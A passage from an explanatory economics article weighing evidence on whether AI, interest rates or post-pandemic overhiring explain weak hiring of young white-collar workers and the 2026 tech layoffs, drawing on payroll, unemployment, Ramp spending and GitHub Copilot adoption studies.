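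Two features of the data do point toward AI. Employment of young workers declined in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The decline was also steadily smaller in older age groups. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce either pattern.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, and adjusting for education would then remove part of its real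 effect.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table shows how much more slowly young workers' employment grew from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 13 points slower | 2 points slower |
| Professional, information and financial services | 23 points slower | 21 points slower |
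| Education, health and public administration | 7 points slower | 25 points faster |

The national gap of 2 points is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But the two sources match closely for the group of industries that includes most technology companies, so the weak market for young workers there is probably not specific to ADP's clients.

### Interest rates, overhiring and the timing problem

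ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when tech hiring was already falling. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, while online business was booming and borrowing was cheap. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to bring down inflation.

Higher interest rates hurt companies whose profits are far in the future. A software project that will pay $100 million in ten years is worth about $82 million today to an investor who wants a 2 percent annual return, and about $56 million to one who wants 6 percent. If the project costs $70 million, mostly in salaries, it makes sense only at the lower rate. At the higher rate, the company would stop hiring for it even if AI did not exist.

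HCAMag's *The information sector has been shrinking for 3 years* reports that the information sector began shrinking in February 2023 and has lost 227,000 jobs since that January. When the decline began, ChatGPT was about three months old, and few companies could have reorganized around it.

Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, called AI an "easy way out" for executives who had overhired. His explanation fits the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 best. By 2026 many companies had already made several rounds of cuts, so any that were still overstaffed must have kept their extra workers, as critics said Block did, or hired too many again, as Meta partly did.

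*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits in a given month. Workers in AI-exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk than others, such as construction workers. That gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off.

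The researchers also compared two statistical models. In the model without interest rates, exposed occupations seemed to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Once the researchers allowed those occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the period after the launch explained almost nothing more. A researcher who treats November 2022 as the start of AI's influence can therefore attribute to AI a setback that began when rates rose.

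New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before late 2022. Brookings describes research on job postings that found a similar result.

That is strong evidence that AI did not start the slump, but weaker evidence that it played no part later. Interest rates and the use of AI were both much higher in 2024 than in early 2022, so estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. The LinkedIn job histories end in December 2024 and the unemployment records in October 2025, before nearly all the layoffs that companies attributed to AI in 2026.

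Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers barely changed. This is only partial evidence against the interest-rate explanation. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture what happened to software companies in 2022.

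Their evidence on the pandemic boom is more convincing. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. A reversal of the boom would explain only the first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap was still widening in 2026, well after interest rates had peaked.

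A general hiring slowdown could still explain some of those 17 points, because it affects people starting a career more than people who already have jobs. Workers in exposed occupations more often start at 22 or older, after college, so a hiring freeze could hit that age group especially hard. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting age is smaller.

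The two accounts may describe different years. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to their earlier analysis, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI models were far more capable and more companies were using them. The most plausible explanation is that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the slump and AI helped prolong it for people starting out.

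### Companies that bought AI

An exposure score is the same for every employer, so it can't distinguish a company that has adopted AI from one that hasn't. Kharazian and colleagues used spending records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays companies' bills. They matched 21,559 US companies to employment histories that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

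Among the third of AI adopters that spent the most per employee, employment rose about 10 percent in the two years after adoption, and entry-level employment rose 12 percent. These companies also employed more people in engineering and customer service, where AI might have been most likely to replace people. Employment at the other two-thirds did not change significantly.

The study can't show that AI layoffs are a pretext, although it has often been cited as proof. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* presented it as showing "exactly the opposite" of what chief executives were saying. One problem is that the companies behind the study's 10 percent increase are much smaller than those making large layoffs. The increase comes from 1,664 heavy spenders with an average of 27 employees, so it amounts to fewer than three people at a company of that size. Amazon's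 30,000 cuts equal the combined staff of about 1,100 such companies.

Even for small companies, AI may not have caused the growth. The typical company that went on to spend heavily on AI was already growing by 8.9 percent a year before adopting it, compared with 1.6 percent at companies that never adopted it. Adopters were also more than three times as likely to have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised $5 million will probably buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same few months, without either causing the other.

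Kharazian and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing companies that adopted AI with companies that adopted it later and spent at a similar rate. This is much better than comparing them with companies that never adopted AI, but it doesn't explain why one company adopted in March and another in September. If the March adopter raised its money earlier, the same problem remains. The heavy spenders also differed detectably from their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption. If the months were independent, chance alone would produce, on average, about one such difference in every two 11-month checks.

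The small amount spent is another reason to doubt that AI caused the growth. Heavy spenders paid about $34 a month per employee for AI in their first three months, or roughly $11,000 a year for a company of 27. Three more employees at these companies' average salary would cost about $377,000 a year. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same doubt. By comparison, the software company that doubled its developers' output was spending $856 a month on AI for each developer.

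Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result, because it benefits when its customers grow and spend more. Two of the three authors work there. Ramp manages payments for about 70,000 organizations and uses AI heavily itself, according to The Jerusalem Post. Its *Companies hire more after AI adoption* dismissed earlier research as partly "self-interested punditry". The researchers tried several ways of measuring how intensively a company used AI before choosing one, which gave them some freedom to arrive at a striking number, but they explained their choice and published the failed checks. Ramp's interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but a bigger weakness is that companies choose for themselves whether to buy AI.

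*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) avoids that weakness. It covers 5,414 large companies that employed 38 percent of US programmers. All were customers of GitHub, the code-sharing service, when GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. Large companies tend to buy new software when they review an existing contract, because their lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. GitHub had scheduled those reviews before Copilot went on sale, so a company with a review in February was likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

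A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower. Only some of the reviewed companies had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that their technical hiring fell by 29 percent, equivalent to a drop from about 55 hires a quarter to 39.

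Hiring of junior software engineers fell about 40 percent at these companies, while hiring of experienced engineers didn't change. Technical workers didn't leave at a higher rate, so the companies weren't using layoffs to adjust. Two checks support the conclusion that Copilot was responsible. Contract reviews didn't affect technical hiring before Copilot existed, and afterward they didn't affect hiring of other professionals, such as accountants.

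This is the best evidence that AI reduced employment opportunities in programming, and it concerns hiring rather than layoffs. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon, but it is unclear which way this might bias the result, which could appeal to executives who buy Copilot and alarm the programmers who use it. The bigger limitation is that the data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Companies that adopted programming agents in 2026 may have reacted differently, including by laying people off.

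A simpler study of the same data could have mistaken either of two differences for an effect of AI. Compared with companies that never bought Copilot, adopters' hiring fell 10.1 percent after late 2022, but their technical workforce was 6.7 percent larger. Both differences arose largely because the adopters had hired so many people in 2021, which made their later hiring look weak and their headcount look strong.

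Copilot explains only part of the decline in tech hiring. At companies that never adopted it, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in hiring for technical occupations after 2022 to broader conditions in those occupations.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in headcount among America's biggest listed companies as they adopted AI through 2025, but said layoffs might come later. Annual headcounts to 2025 would not include the 2026 job cuts at Block, Atlassian and Meta.

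### Executives' forecasts and the productivity test

In a survey, executives in the United States and Europe said they expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7 percent over three years. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization, published the results as a working paper in February 2026. At a company with 10,000 employees, a 0.7 percent reduction would be 70 jobs, which the company could easily cut by not replacing some of the people who quit or retire.

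The forecast makes Block's 40 percent cut look exceptional, but it doesn't show that Block was wrong about AI. An average reduction of 0.7 percent could mean that every company expects a tiny cut, or that one company in 20 expects to lose 14 percent of its staff and the rest expect no change. The executives also answered before seeing most of the year's progress in programming agents.

Businesses also report little effect so far. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5 percent of businesses reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

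In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, like J. P. Gownder of Forrester, checked productivity for signs that AI was replacing workers. If AI were replacing large numbers of workers, output per hour would be growing faster, because companies would be producing the same amount with fewer people. Productivity growth had not sped up, so Oxford Economics called the evidence of AI-driven job losses "patchy", according to The Irish Times.

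Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so productivity was not growing unusually fast even though AI had become much more capable.

But the test can detect only replacement on an enormous scale. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Even if every announced cut took place and AI did all the work just as well, national output per hour would rise by only about 0.1 percent, too little to notice among normal quarterly changes. AI would have to take over about 1.6 million jobs of average productivity in a year to add one percentage point to productivity growth.

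Productivity data also can't rule out layoffs made to pay for AI. When a company closes a podcast studio to buy chips, it loses the podcasts along with the employees who made them, so its output per hour may not rise.

### Few layoffs and weak hiring

Layoffs across the economy were low in 2026. First-time claims for unemployment benefits fell in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969, The Irish Times reports. In November, unemployment was 4.0 percent, but hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 from the month before, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

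A company can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees, and 100 leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If it fills only 50 of those positions, it ends the year with 950 people without layoffs. Nobody files for unemployment benefits, and Challenger may have no announcement to count. The 50 people the insurer would otherwise have hired are worse off, but they don't know they would have been hired.

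A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which study the labor market, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

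The 1.5 million missing jobs are the gap between actual employment and an extrapolated trend, and higher interest rates alone could have pushed employment below that trend. The comparison also starts in April 2023, soon after a hiring boom. Still, the gap is more than ten times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. If AI accounted for only a tenth of the missing jobs, it would have prevented about as many jobs as employers said it eliminated in those months.

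Job postings also suggest that employers want people with more experience. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026 entry-level postings were 7.5 percent lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 percent higher. According to SIEPR, postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. Demand for programmers had therefore begun to recover, though probably less for beginners, if Raymond and Dillon's results still hold.

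Lisa Simon, the chief economist at Revelio Labs and a co-author of the Ramp study and Frank and colleagues' paper, thinks AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring. She told the Financial Times that employees can do a little more with AI, so companies "have got away with not hiring at the usual rate". She doesn't find the large layoff announcements credible. Her view is consistent with the Copilot study, in which a tool that saved programmers some time led companies to recruit fewer beginners and keep their existing staff.

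Weak hiring may still have contributed to some of the layoffs. When few companies are recruiting, fewer employees resign, so a company that wants to shrink can't rely on people leaving. If only 30 of the insurer's 1,000 employees leave in a year, it has to dismiss 20 more to get down to 950, even if it hires no one. AI could therefore lead to a layoff at a company that needs only slightly fewer staff, because too few people resign.

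Layoffs and reduced hiring can have the same cause, and the counterfactual test applies to both, but they affect different people. Evidence that companies hired fewer 23-year-old programmers because of Copilot doesn't show why Amazon dismissed experienced managers. Nor does a low layoff rate show that AI left the job market unharmed, since AI may still have reduced hiring.

### Why national data can't settle the cuts at large tech companies

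Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had cut nearly 50,000 jobs by July. Even if all those jobs had been in the United States, they would have made up about 0.03 percent of national employment. A survey of 60,000 randomly chosen workers would include about 19 of the people affected, too few to determine why the four companies made their cuts.

Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI can show whether AI is taking over tasks, because programmers and support agents should then lose more jobs than people whose work AI can't do. It is much less useful for showing whether companies are cutting staff to pay for AI. If Meta cuts recruiters, hardware engineers and lawyers to pay for data centers, the people dismissed may have high or low exposure. The lack of a gap in job losses between exposed and unexposed occupations is therefore evidence against widespread replacement of workers by AI, but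 not against AI spending as a cause of layoffs.

The data center build-out can distort the comparison between occupations with high and low exposure to AI, because it needs electricians and construction workers, whose occupations have low exposure. If AI spending raises employment in those occupations and leaves programmers' employment unchanged, exposed occupations will fall behind even though AI hasn't replaced any workers.

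The company studies don't solve the problem for the largest employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which employers had adopted AI because the ADP records conceal employers' identities. Most of the heavy spenders in Ramp's data were tiny companies. Raymond and Dillon studied large companies but gave each one equal weight, so a company with 200,000 employees affected their average no more than one with 2,000. They found that layoffs didn't rise on average, but a handful of companies could still have had large layoffs.

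State records give a somewhat closer measure of the technology industry. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in computing and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's launch in California and Washington, where many of the largest tech companies are based. They acknowledge that timing alone can't rule out AI as a contributor there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a separate study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

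These are the most relevant signs of AI-related layoffs in public employment data, but they don't distinguish between the possible causes. An unemployment claim may record a programmer's occupation and state, but not whether AI now writes the code, whether the employer needed cash for chips, or whether the project was a mistake from the start.
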